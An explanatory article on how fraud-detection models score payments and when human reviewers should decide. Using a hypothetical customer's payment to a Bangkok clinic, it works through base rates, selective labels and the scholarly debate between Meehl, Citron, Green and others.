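# Human judgment in high-stakes AI decisions: missing context, rare cases and inherited bias in fraud detection

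## How a fraud-detection system decides

Fraud detection means finding the few payments, benefit claims or tax returns that involve theft or deception among large numbers that don't. Banks, card companies, online shops and public agencies all do this, and many use a statistical model for the first assessment because no staff could read every case. In 2024, people made about 111 billion payments with cards issued in the European Economic Area, of which about 17 million were fraudulent, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank.

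Fraud-detection models also flag many payments that are unusual but legitimate. Depending on how the bank or agency arranges the work, a person may review the flag and confirm or lift it, or may never see it. Whether people should make the final decision, and in which cases, depends first on how the system reaches its decision.

Ana, a hypothetical bank customer, has only ever spent money in Lisbon. At three in the morning she pays €4,800 by card to a clinic in Bangkok, where her brother has had an accident. The payment is genuine, but her bank's model estimates a 25% chance of fraud.

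### From payment to decision

The model works from inputs, which are the facts about a payment that the bank holds in a form a computer can process. For a card payment, these typically include the amount, the time, the merchant's type of business and country, and the card's past use. An online shop may add the delivery address, the items in the basket, the type of browser and the apparent location of the buyer's device. In Ana's case, the inputs include the time, the amount, the country (Thailand) and years of purchases in one city, but not the phone call about her brother.

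The model uses the inputs to compute a fraud score, which estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. A score is calibrated when it matches the actual rate of fraud, so that about 25 of every 100 payments scored at 25% turn out to be fraudulent. If Ana's score is calibrated, her payment is three times as likely to be legitimate as fraudulent. Calibration is hard to maintain. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a study by staff of the travel site Booking.com, points out that fraudsters change their methods and that the share of fraud can change quickly, so a score that was accurate on last season's data may not be accurate now.

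Someone has to decide which action follows from each range of scores. The score at which the action changes is the threshold, and most systems need at least two. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a working example at a large, unnamed online merchant, with data from the autumn of 2019. The merchant's model scored every transaction from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approved transactions scoring under 500, which were 82.1% of the total, and rejected those scoring 617 or more, another 3.2%. Human analysts reviewed the transactions in between. By subtraction, this review band held about one transaction in seven, though it covered only a small part of the scale. Rules specific to the merchant sent some further transactions to review whatever their score.

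An analyst at this merchant could approve the transaction, decline it, or escalate it to a more senior colleague, who would research it further or contact the customer. Escalation was much more likely to produce the right answer but took far more time.

Rules written by people run alongside the model. In the arrangement that Tax and colleagues describe, fraud investigators who notice a new pattern write a rule to catch it, and a decision system combines the rules with the model's score. A rule and the score can conflict. If Ana's bank had a rule against first payments of more than €3,000 on a new continent, the rule could block her payment whatever the score. The decision system can also hold a request until someone has dealt with it, or let the request through and start an investigation afterwards. This choice matters a great deal for a payment that leaves the bank within seconds, but may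 not matter much for a purchase that ships next week.

The system can also ask the customer to confirm a payment, which is milder than blocking it. European rules require strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, so payers must prove their identity in two independent ways, for example with a passcode and a fingerprint. The EBA and ECB report lower fraud rates for card payments with this check. However, it covered only about 40% of electronic card payments by number in 2024, and it may not apply when the other party is outside the EEA, as Ana's clinic is.

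Asking the customer to confirm a payment can also fail to catch fraud. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the yearly count by the British banking industry's trade body, describes how criminals talk customers into giving up their one-time passcodes. Criminals also persuade people to make the payment themselves. Manipulation of the payer accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in the EEA in 2024, though for only a small part of card fraud. A familiar pretext is that a relative has been hurt abroad. If Ana taps "yes" on a message from the bank, the bank learns that she made the payment, but not whether the clinic is real.

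The bank can let the €4,800 payment through, ask Ana to confirm it, hold it for an analyst, or refuse it. In what follows, 25% is within the bank's review band.

### Learning from past cases

The model learns to score payments by training on a large set of past ones, each labeled with its recorded outcome, "fraud" or "not fraud". Training adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. The labels come from investigators who have examined a case and from outside reports, such as a card issuer's notice that a customer has disputed a charge. Ana's 25% therefore means roughly that one in four past payments with similar inputs was labeled "fraud".

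A different method, anomaly detection, needs no fraud labels. It measures how far a payment departs from the normal pattern for that customer or for customers in general. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010) already distinguished systems that train on labelled cases from those that train only on legitimate cases or on unlabelled data. It also reported an argument for working without labels, which is that fraudsters try hard to make their transactions look legitimate. Anomaly detection is attractive because it can detect new kinds of fraud. *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (2019) describes this use for models that group payments by similarity.

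Ana's payment shows why the two methods are not interchangeable. It is highly unusual by any measure, with a new country, a new kind of merchant, an odd hour and a very large sum, but it is less clear that it looks like fraud. The average fraudulent card payment was about €76 in the EEA in 2024 and €129 in Belgium in 2025, according to National Bank of Belgium figures in WAM's *Value of fraudulent transactions rises by 35% to €369 million in 2025* (2026). Her €4,800 card payment would be unusually large even among fraudulent ones. But the Bangkok address does count against her, because the fraud rate on card payments to parties outside the EEA was seventeen times the domestic rate.

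The system can also miss fraud. UK Finance observes that investment scams often start with small payments that may not appear unusual, and by the time the sums are large, the payee is familiar. An anomaly detector would tend to stop Ana and miss the scam. A model might do better in both cases if it had good labels to learn from.

### Late reports and missing outcomes

The labels that mark payments as fraudulent or legitimate often arrive late, because the bank usually learns of a fraud only when a customer reads a statement and complains. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured this delay in a real card system. Only 1% of the compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day; for the large majority it took up to a week or ten days. Other frauds stay hidden much longer, since the victim of a romance or investment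 scam can take years to realise it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". During this period, a bank cannot directly measure whether its model still works.

*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes one way to handle the delay in customer reports. The system raises a small fixed number of alerts each day, and investigators check them. Their findings train one model, while the slower customer reports train another. The final score is a weighted mix of the two models' scores. The investigators' quick findings keep the system up to date with new methods of fraud.

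If labels arrive late for reasons unrelated to the model's decision or the outcome, the bank's estimate of its own accuracy is out of date but not biased. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) makes this point precise. The estimate becomes biased when the model's decision determines which labels arrive at all. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a medical paper, credits it to 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

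When a bank approves a payment, it later sees whether the customer disputes the charge. When it blocks a payment, there is no charge to dispute, so the bank never learns whether the payment would have been fraud. If it blocks Ana's payment to the clinic, its records look the same as if it had blocked a thief's.

According to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), organisations commonly make the gap worse by entering blocked cases into the next round of training as though they were confirmed frauds. The next model would then learn from Ana's payment that large night-time payments to foreign clinics are fraudulent, and would score the next such payment higher. The practice also distorts the measured error rate, because every wrongly blocked payment counts as a caught fraud. In the paper's simulation of a real system, the operator believed it was flagging 5% of legitimate cases, but the true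 rate was much higher.

A group of customers whom the system always refuses can disappear from the data. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, analyse this problem in consumer finance, where an applicant whom the lender never accepts can never show that she would have repaid. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that an algorithm that never observes outcomes for a group can learn nothing about that group unless someone adds an assumption. Chien and colleagues examine two ways to obtain the missing outcomes. Recourse gives people a way to get a refusal changed, while random exploration has the lender accept a few applicants whom the model would refuse and see whether they repay. A bank that did the same with payments would deliberately let some thefts through to learn how many of its refusals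 were mistaken. Calling Ana would be a cheaper way to find out whether one refusal was mistaken, provided she answers and the caller can tell a genuine customer from a deceived one.

In benefit and tax work the gap lies on the other side. An agency learns the truth about the claims it investigates and little about the ones it leaves alone, so "no fraud found" often means that nobody looked. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats such cases as unlabelled rather than as verified honest ones. If a claim has a true probability *p* of being fraudulent, and audits fail to record a share *η* of all fraud, then the probability that the record shows fraud is

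(1 − *η*) × *p*.

If 5% of claims are fraudulent and 40% of that fraud goes unrecorded, the files will show a fraud rate of 3%. The formula assumes that every fraudulent claim is equally likely to go unrecorded. Where investigators have concentrated on certain neighbourhoods or nationalities, this assumption fails, and the fraud labels are skewed towards those groups as well as incomplete.

### Why most flags fall on honest customers

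Even with perfect labels, a fraud-detection system would flag more honest people than fraudsters, because fraud is rare. The share of all cases that are fraudulent is called the base rate. When it is low, wrongly flagging a small percentage of honest people produces more flags than correctly flagging a large percentage of fraudsters.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. Its system catches 800 of the frauds (80%) and misses 200, which are called false negatives. It wrongly flags only 0.5% of the 999,000 legitimate payments, but that produces 4,995 false positives, bringing the total number of flagged payments to 5,795. The system's precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 800 ÷ 5,795, or about 14%. For each fraud it catches, it flags about six legitimate payments. An analyst who spent five minutes on each flagged payment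 would need about 480 hours to review them all.

A base rate of 0.1% is higher than the official rates. The EBA and ECB put fraud at 0.015% of all card payments by number in 2024, and at 0.068% of remote card payments, which are those made online or by telephone. The overall rate was almost the same in the euro area in the first half of 2025, at 0.016%, according to Central Bank of Cyprus figures reported in Cyprus Mail's *Fraudsters target high-value credit transfers in Cyprus as losses double* (2026). The next table repeats the calculation at the official rates for the same assumed system, which catches 80% of frauds and flags 0.5% of legitimate payments.

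| Base rate | Frauds per million payments | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments flagged | Precision | Legitimate payments flagged per fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (worked example) | 1,000 | 800 | 4,995 | 13.8% | 6 |
| 0.068% (remote card payments, EEA, 2024) | 680 | 544 | 4,997 | 9.8% | 9 |
| 0.015% (all card payments, EEA, 2024) | 150 | 120 | 4,999 | 2.3% | 42 |

The official rates make the system look much worse, but they count only frauds that went through, while a model also has to assess attempts that fail. According to UK Finance, British banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. If the same share of attempted card frauds in Europe were stopped, measured by number rather than value, attempted fraud would run at a little over three times the official rates, or about 0.05% of all card payments and 0.23% of remote ones. That is a large assumption.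 The round figure of 0.1% falls between these two rates.

At this volume, even a small error rate affects many people. The euro area recorded about nine million fraudulent transactions, worth €1.9 billion, in the second half of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026). If detection systems flagged six honest customers for each of those transactions, they would raise 54 million false flags in half a year. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because official reports document fraud far better than false flags.

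Independent figures for false positives are scarce. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that 15% of the transactions in one merchant's review band in 2019 were fraudulent, which is the nearest real counterpart to the 14%. The two figures are close partly by luck. The 15% excludes payments that the system rejected automatically, and some of the researchers worked for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. Still, the figure comes from transaction records, and it means that roughly six of every seven payments sent to the merchant's analysts were legitimate.

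Commercial figures deserve more suspicion. Finextra's blog post *False positives, real revenue damage* repeats an unsourced estimate that as many as 15% of all payments made without the card present are wrongly declined. As a rough check, the merchant could have wrongly declined 15% of its transactions only if it had refused nearly every legitimate payment in its review band and nearly all of its automatic rejections had also been mistakes. Banks decline payments too, so one merchant's figures can't disprove the estimate, but 15% looks far too high for an ordinary shop. Javelin Strategy & Research's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* estimates that one consumer in fifteen was wrongly declined in 2017. That estimate is old, promotes a paid report, and counts people over a year, so it isn't comparable with a rate per payment.

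A bank can raise its threshold to flag fewer honest customers, but it will then miss more fraud. Where to set the threshold depends on the costs of approving, blocking and reviewing payments. No threshold can separate an honest payment from a fraudulent one with the same score. Three limits of the model can make such payments harder to tell apart. Missing context is a fact that would change the decision but is not among the inputs, such as the accident in Bangkok. Rare cases have few counterparts in the training data, so their scores are based on little evidence. Inherited bias is error that the model learns from its labels when earlier decisions about whom to investigate or refuse fell more heavily on some people than on others.

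### What a wrong flag can cost

A false positive can cause anything from brief embarrassment to the loss of a livelihood. A declined card is usually the mildest form, because the customer can often pay another way. After consulting the analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that the merchant loses the sale in half of such cases and the customer's future business in one in ten. These estimates cover only the merchant's losses. The harm to Ana depends on whether the clinic will treat her brother tonight without the €4,800, which the bank's data doesn't record.

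Freezing an account blocks rent and grocery payments as well as the suspicious one, and the freeze lasts until someone lifts it. A claimant whose benefit is stopped may have no other income. She also cannot switch to another provider, so the agency does not face the pressure that a shop does when it drives customers away.

An accusation of fraud differs from all of these because it is a claim about what a person did, whereas declining a payment only expresses doubt about the payment. An accusation can also lead to demands for repayment, penalties or prosecution. The same fraud score cannot justify all of these actions. A score of 25% is a good reason to telephone Ana, but not to accuse her of a crime. Even at a well-calibrated 90%, one in ten people accused on the score alone would be innocent.

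Missed fraud also harms customers, who bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in the EEA in 2024 and 38% of the losses from card fraud. A system that let every payment through to spare honest customers a delay would therefore hurt other honest customers.

### Where people come into the decision

When a bank or an agency promises "human judgment", it may mean very different things. One is the judgment of the people who design the system. They choose the inputs, write the rules and set the thresholds, and so decide thousands of cases at once without seeing any of them. If Ana's bank set its blocking threshold at 20%, the person who chose that threshold would in a sense have refused her payment months before she made it.

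Most people picture human oversight as an analyst reviewing a case before the system acts. The analyst sees one payment and can release it. The value of this review depends on how much time the analyst has and what the screen shows, and an experiment with professional fraud analysts has tested part of this. The number of alerts also matters. Tax and colleagues warn that investigators who receive too many false alarms grow tired of alarms, and at a precision of 14%, 86% of alerts are false. The same investigators supply labels for the next model, so mistakes made in a hasty review can harm that model too.

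Contacting the customer, by telephone or in person, provides new information that isn't on the screen. Under the Banking Protocol, a British scheme, staff in bank branches learn to recognise signs that a customer is being defrauded and can call the police. UK Finance reports a case from April 2025 in which two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their guttering and came back to the branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. Because the customers were authorising the payments themselves, they would have answered yes to a message asking them to confirm.

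Appeals are inherently slow because they can begin only after the bank or agency has acted. Ana, for example, could not appeal until the bank had refused the clinic. Someone with the power to reverse the decision then hears the customer's side, and if they give it a serious hearing, the bank or agency learns of an outcome it would otherwise have missed. But appeals come only from people who know they can complain and have the time and confidence to do so, which makes them a poor sample of everyone the system has wronged.

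## Four views on who should decide

The argument about whether people or formulas should decide is older than fraud-detection software, and most of it concerns other subjects, such as parole, bail, medical treatment and welfare benefits. Four positions recur. Some writers want a person to decide, or at least to be able to overrule the model, whenever a mistake would do serious harm. Others point to a long record of formulas predicting better than experts, and would leave most decisions to the model. Many practitioners would give each case to whichever handles it better. And some critics would first ask whether to adopt the system at all, because a reviewer can't repair one that should never have been adopted. Nearly everyone who holds one of these positions allows exceptions.

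### A person should decide when the stakes are high

The legal case for human decisions starts from due process, the principle in American law that a government must give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes something important from them. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that software was eroding both protections. Computers had once helped officials apply rules, but by 2008 they had become the main decision makers in ending many people's food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Some systems kept no record of the facts and rules behind a decision. A claimant who doesn't know why her benefits stopped may not ask for a hearing, and would struggle to argue her case at one.

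Several of Citron's examples come from Colorado's benefits system, whose programmers changed some of the state's rules while translating them into code. The software asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, and a programming error subjected breast cancer patients to income and asset limits that the law didn't allow. Individual hearings are a poor remedy for such errors, because American courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its value. An expert who can explain the software is expensive and one claimant's benefit is small, so a court probably won't require one, even though the expert might find a mistake that affects thousands of other people.

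Citron argues for keeping people in individual decisions by distinguishing rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of fifty miles an hour, fixes the outcome in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, requires someone to judge the circumstances afterwards. Software applies rules, and so does a trained fraud model, since it gives the same score to the same inputs. Citron therefore holds that agencies should not automate policies that let people plead "extenuating circumstances that software cannot anticipate". The accident in Bangkok is one such circumstance.

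In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe how relevant facts get lost. An automated system for deciding who should have a state-provided caregiver included a question about foot problems. An assessor who visited one applicant recorded none, because the applicant was an amputee. They use the case to show that people can only give evidence that the software has a field for. It also shows that having a person present isn't enough, since the assessor could see the problem but only had authority to fill in the form.

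The same chapter also argues that when software decides, responsibility can be spread among so many people that nobody seems to have made the decision, whereas a claimant can question an official whose name she knows. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extend this demand for accountability to scoring systems in general. They want regulators to be able to test these systems, and people whom a score has miscategorized to have a meaningful chance to challenge the result.

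*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, a 2021 book chapter, rejects bargains in which vulnerable people give up basic rights in return for automated justice, even if someone calculates that they would be better off. This position doesn't depend on human decisions being more accurate, so evidence about accuracy can't refute it. Citron's position depends partly on consequences. She prefers well-designed automation where consistency matters more than discretion, where the issue needs no judgment about the particular situation, or where human prejudice is a greater danger than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) also don't want to deny agencies modern technology, but they would have agencies adopt a tool only when it strengthens the public's grounds for accepting the agencies' authority.

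People who depend on benefits seem to want human decisions too. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports three surveys with more than 3,200 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between a human decision after a longer wait, for example eight weeks, and a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of wrongful rejection. Many people would accept slightly more errors for a shorter wait, but benefit recipients rejected the AI significantly more often than non-recipients did. Non-recipients also overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

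The AI in this choice was always less accurate, so people may have refused it because they disliked errors rather than machines. A recipient who would miss the rent after a wrongful rejection may sensibly prefer the slower official, whatever she thinks of computers. The British survey offers stronger evidence that people object to the AI itself, because many participants said they would prefer human caseworkers even if the AI were equally fast and accurate. Offering an appeal to a human administrator did little to change their minds, which is awkward for any agency that automates its decisions and relies on appeals for human involvement. Still, the surveys measured what people want from a hypothetical system, and someone can prefer a caseworker who would in fact treat her worse.

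It is less clear how far all this applies to a bank. Constitutional due process binds governments, and Barocas and colleagues note that companies are often legally free to make poorly reasoned decisions. One excuse for this freedom is that a rejected customer can go elsewhere, but Ana probably can't change banks before her payment to the clinic is due.

### The model should usually decide

The psychologist Paul Meehl took the opposite view in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He held that, under three conditions, a formula based on past rates would never do worse than an expert's informal judgment. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets out these conditions, which people who cite the argument often leave out. There must be a short list of possible outcomes, such as a prisoner reoffending or not reoffending on parole. The expert and the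 formula must have the same data. Whoever compares them must count how often each is right over many cases.

The formula can be very simple, as the oldest study in Meehl's book shows. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave men who appeared before the Illinois parole board one point for each of 21 favourable facts, such as having held a job. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess then compared his formula with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. When predicting that a man would keep to his parole, the formula was correct 86% of the time, and the psychiatrists 85% and 80%. When predicting a violation, the formula was correct 51% of the time, and the psychiatrists 30% and 51%. The formula beat the better psychiatrist by one percentage point on the first measure and tied on the second, but neither psychiatrist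 matched it on both. It also made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists were uncertain about some.

Later reviews found the same pattern on a larger scale. The best known is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of earlier studies, by Grove and colleagues (2000). Recht reports that it covered 136 comparisons between experts and mechanical rules. The rule was better by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and the expert was clearly better in fewer than 6%. In 48 comparisons compiled by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), statistics did better in 52%, the two were about even in 38%, and the expert did better in 10%. These figures are strong evidence that experts seldom beat a formula, but weaker evidence that experts are bad, since they did about as well or better in roughly half of the comparisons.

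Much of the formula's advantage comes from consistency. Dawes, Faust and Meehl observed in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that a formula always draws the same conclusion from the same facts, while an expert's conclusion can shift with tiredness, recent experience or the order of the facts. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein named their book *Noise* (2021) after this unwanted variation. They asked underwriters at an insurance company to price the same risks independently, and the typical difference between two underwriters was 55%. The company's executives had expected about 10%.

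A short calculation shows what inconsistency costs. Recht uses the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the squared distance between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, counted as 1 for fraud and 0 for no fraud. If a share *q* of payments with identical inputs is fraudulent, a forecaster who gives *p* for all of them has an average penalty of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

The average penalty is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For payments with the same inputs as Ana's, *q* is 25%, and a model that gives 25% every time has an average penalty of 0.1875. Suppose an analyst who sees the same screen gives 10% on half of the days and 40% on the rest. Her average estimate is also 25%, but her average penalty rises to 0.21. She cannot get it below 0.1875 if she has only those inputs and must treat identical inputs alike.

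If the analyst phones Ana, the calculation no longer applies, because the call gives the analyst a fact that isn't among the inputs. A call that perfectly separated genuine from fraudulent customers would reduce the analyst's penalty to zero. Meehl allowed for such facts, giving the example of a habitual filmgoer who has just broken his leg, but he wanted someone to count how often experts are right when they claim to have found an exception. On this point, he wrote, "always the actuary will have the final word".

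The most prominent modern study in this tradition is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which concerns bail. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on past cases from New York City, where judges must decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In their simulation, releasing defendants by the model's ranking could have cut crime by up to about 25% with the same number in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to about 42% with no more crime. Because of selective labels, they had to use differences in leniency between judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The study is now dated, as it used cases from before 2014 and a much older kind of model than today's. Its results were also simulated, and in a real court they would have depended on judges following the algorithm.

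Not every commercial tool performs so well. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites research on COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a formula with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 137. These results give no reason to buy COMPAS, though Meehl's followers could reply that they only confirm the power of simple formulas.

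Card payments are also too fast and too numerous for people to review them all. The EEA's figures for 2024 include 111 billion card payments, or about 3,500 a second, and software often has only milliseconds to score each one. If each analyst spent five minutes on a payment and worked 1,600 hours a year, reviewing every payment would take nearly six million full-time analysts. Reviewing only a flagged 0.5% would take about 29,000, which is expensive but imaginable for a continent's banks. People can therefore make the final decision on some card payments, but only after software has selected which ones they see.

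Meehl still thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions, and sometimes for observing a patient and recording what a formula needs. Recht accepts the statistical result but warns that formulas become less accurate as the population changes, and that practitioners who defer to them all day may lose their expertise. He also objects to judging methods by their average accuracy, since a person harmed by a decision, like Ana, cares more about her own case than about the average. Meehl's side can fairly reply that other customers are individuals too, and that a method with more errors harms more of them.

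### Model and person should divide the cases

The comparisons that Meehl and Grove collected are averages over whole sets of cases, so they don't show whether experts did better on some part of each set. Suppose a bank has flagged 1,000 payments, of which 800 are of a familiar kind and 200 are unusual.

| Who decides | Correct on 800 familiar cases | Correct on 200 odd cases | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
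| Model | 98% | 58% | 90% |
| Analyst | 87% | 77% | 85% |
| Model on familiar cases, analyst on odd ones | 98% | 77% | 93.8% |

The model outperforms the analyst by five points in the kind of comparison Meehl describes, but the bank would still do best to give the unusual cases to the analyst. This is the strongest argument for dividing the work between them, and it doesn't assume that people are better in general.

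Both camps have supplied criteria for dividing the decisions. Citron would automate where consistency matters most and keep officials where the law calls for judgment. Meehl's conditions lead to a similar division, since they leave to formulas only the questions with a few possible answers and machine-readable data. The two sets of criteria can still conflict, as they may over whether to release Ana's payment. That question has only a few possible answers, so Meehl's conditions would let a formula decide it. But it may also depend on an extenuating circumstance, which calls for a person under Citron's test.

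Companies already divide cases between automated and human decisions, usually by score. The online merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied sent about one transaction in seven to analysts. Wang and colleagues describe two examples from health and insurance. A tool from the American company Optum enrols patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk directly in a special care programme, and refers those above the 55th to their own doctors. Velogica, a system for pricing life insurance, is advertised as sending fewer than 5% of applications for human assessment.

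Dividing cases this way can also make decisions less accurate. If the bank in the example could not tell which payments were odd and sent 200 to the analyst at random, the share of correct decisions would fall to 89%, below the model's own 90%. The benefit also depends on the analyst being better at odd cases, which the table assumes. Computer scientists have developed methods of deferral, in which a system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it, and much of their work goes into choosing which cases to hand over.

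The division also has a drawback for some customers. People who travel often, send money to family abroad, or have irregular incomes will keep ending up among the odd cases. They may get a fairer decision from an analyst than from the model, but they will wait longer for it than everyone else.

### Human review cannot rescue a bad system

The three positions above all assume that the model is worth having. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined what happens when lawmakers assume this too. He collected 41 official texts, including laws, bills and guidance documents, that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The European Union's data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a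 high-risk system.

Green concludes from research on how people work with algorithms that they mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. If so, he argues, the policies do harm, because they let agencies justify using faulty systems by pointing to a safeguard that doesn't work. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the low-level employee who was supposed to catch it. In fraud detection, that employee could easily be an analyst with five minutes per alert.

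Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would shift the burden of proof to agencies that want to use algorithms in high-stakes decisions. Before using one, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all and give evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could not proceed without approval.

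He accepts evidence, including the bail study, that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. He agrees with Citron that government decisions should respond to individual circumstances, but concedes that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable. He would let governments use algorithms, but not let the algorithms run alone.

Wang and colleagues criticize the systems themselves. They use the term predictive optimization for systems in which machine learning predicts a future outcome for an individual and someone uses that prediction to make a decision about the individual. They identified 47 applications from 387 reports, articles and web pages, then chose eight for close study, including COMPAS and tools for hiring, lending and child protection. Their seven objections apply to fraud scores to different degrees.

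| Objection | Example from Wang and colleagues | Bearing on fraud scores |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A higher bail, set because of predicted reoffending, can make reoffending more likely | A well-founded suspicion doesn't settle whether to block, ask or telephone |
| The recorded target differs from what matters | Re-arrest stands in for crime | Disputed charges and past findings stand in for fraud |
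| Training data differ from the cases in use (distribution shift) | In some places that used a pretrial tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data | Fraudsters change methods, and blocked payments leave no outcome |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Some crimes are spur-of-the-moment acts | Weaker, because the fraud is already under way |
| Error rates differ between groups | Calibrated scores can't give groups with different base rates equal false positive rates | Applies wherever recorded fraud rates differ between groups |
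| People can't effectively contest the decision | None of the eight systems offered a satisfactory way to do so | Varies with the bank or agency |
| People adapt to the measure | Defendants can give safer answers to the COMPAS questionnaire | Strong, because fraudsters work at looking legitimate |

Fraud detection fits Wang and colleagues' definition imperfectly. Ana's payment is already either fraudulent or legitimate when the model scores it, and the bank only finds out which later. None of the eight systems detects fraud, either. But Wang and colleagues evidently think their argument applies to fraud detection, since their own summary illustrates the lack of ways to contest decisions with the Dutch welfare-fraud scandal, in which 30,000 parents were wrongly accused.

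They report concrete or partial evidence for all 56 combinations of objection and system. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they chose the eight systems partly for the severity of their consequences and drew the objections from past controversies, and "partial" evidence may come from a related application or from their own analysis. They have shown that the faults are common in important systems, but not how often a typical system has them or whether the people it replaced did better. They therefore conclude that a system's developer should have to show that it is acceptable, whereas critics now have to show that it isn't. The abstract of the 2023 draft called such systems "presumptively illegitimate". The version published in 2024 says more mildly, in substance, that they fail on their own terms, though the authors' website makes the same demand for justification.

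Kleinberg and colleagues had proposed using predicted mortality to decide who should get a new hip or knee. Wang and colleagues calculate that replacing the riskiest tenth of patients would have avoided 10,512 futile operations but postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died. They doubt that patients would accept a rule that is wrong about four people in five. The fraud system in the earlier worked example is wrong about six in seven of the payments it flags. That error rate is easier to defend if a flag leads only to a telephone call than if it stops a benefit, which would be comparable to postponing surgery.

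The authors draw similar distinctions, setting a higher bar for governments than for companies, for burdens than for opportunities, and for decisions that people can't avoid by going elsewhere. They suggest alternatives, such as simple categories that the public can understand and debate, or lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard. An agency could apply the second idea by choosing some claims for investigation at random, which would also supply some of its missing labels. The authors grant that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would cause other serious harm. There is a strong case for applying this exception to card payments, because thieves would quickly notice if a bank stopped checking them.

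### Where the views disagree on the facts

Evidence can't settle the whole dispute, because someone who regards a hearing as an inalienable right won't give it up for a lower error rate. But most of the arguments also rely on factual claims, and six of these matter most for fraud detection.

1. Do reviewers have relevant facts that are missing from the model's inputs? Meehl's comparison assumes that they don't, while Citron's argument about extenuating circumstances needs them to have such facts, or a way to get them.
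2. Who does better on unusual cases? If analysts are no better than the model on odd but legitimate payments, there is little to gain from dividing the work.
3. Do people remove bias or add it? Citron would automate where human prejudice is the greater danger, so her own test depends on the answer.
4. Do reviewers catch the model's mistakes? If Green is right that they mostly don't, the power to overrule a machine protects few people in practice.
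5. Can a bank or agency pick out the right cases for review? In the invented example, random selection turned a gain of almost four points into a loss of one.
6. Could AI investigators take the reviewers' place? Recht notes that language models, which are trained on large amounts of text, can now process health records, and that the range of machine-readable data keeps growing. If software can also question Ana and check her story with the clinic, it can obtain some of the context that once required a person. The demand for someone who can answer for the decision would remain.

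## What the reviewer knows that the model does not

A fraud model calculates its score only from its inputs. Two payments with identical inputs therefore get identical scores, however well the bank has trained the model. The best possible score for both is the share of fraud among all payments with those inputs. More training data will bring the score closer to that share, but it won't show which of the two payments is fraudulent.

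Suppose 100 customers make payments that match Ana's in everything the bank records, including the hour, the amount, the clinic in Bangkok and the years of shopping in one city. If the model's 25% score is calibrated, 75 of these payments are genuine and 25 are fraudulent. All 100 have the same score, so wherever the bank sets its thresholds, it will approve them all, refuse them all or send them all to review. An analyst who looks only at the same inputs can't tell which are fraudulent either. She needs a fact that is more common among the genuine payments than among the fraudulent ones.

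Say the analyst phones Ana and asks for a letter from the hospital. Such a letter turns up, let us assume, in 60% of legitimate cases of this kind and in 2% of frauds. The probability that a payment with a letter is fraudulent is then

0.25 × 0.02 ÷ (0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.60) = 0.005 ÷ 0.455 ≈ 1.1%.

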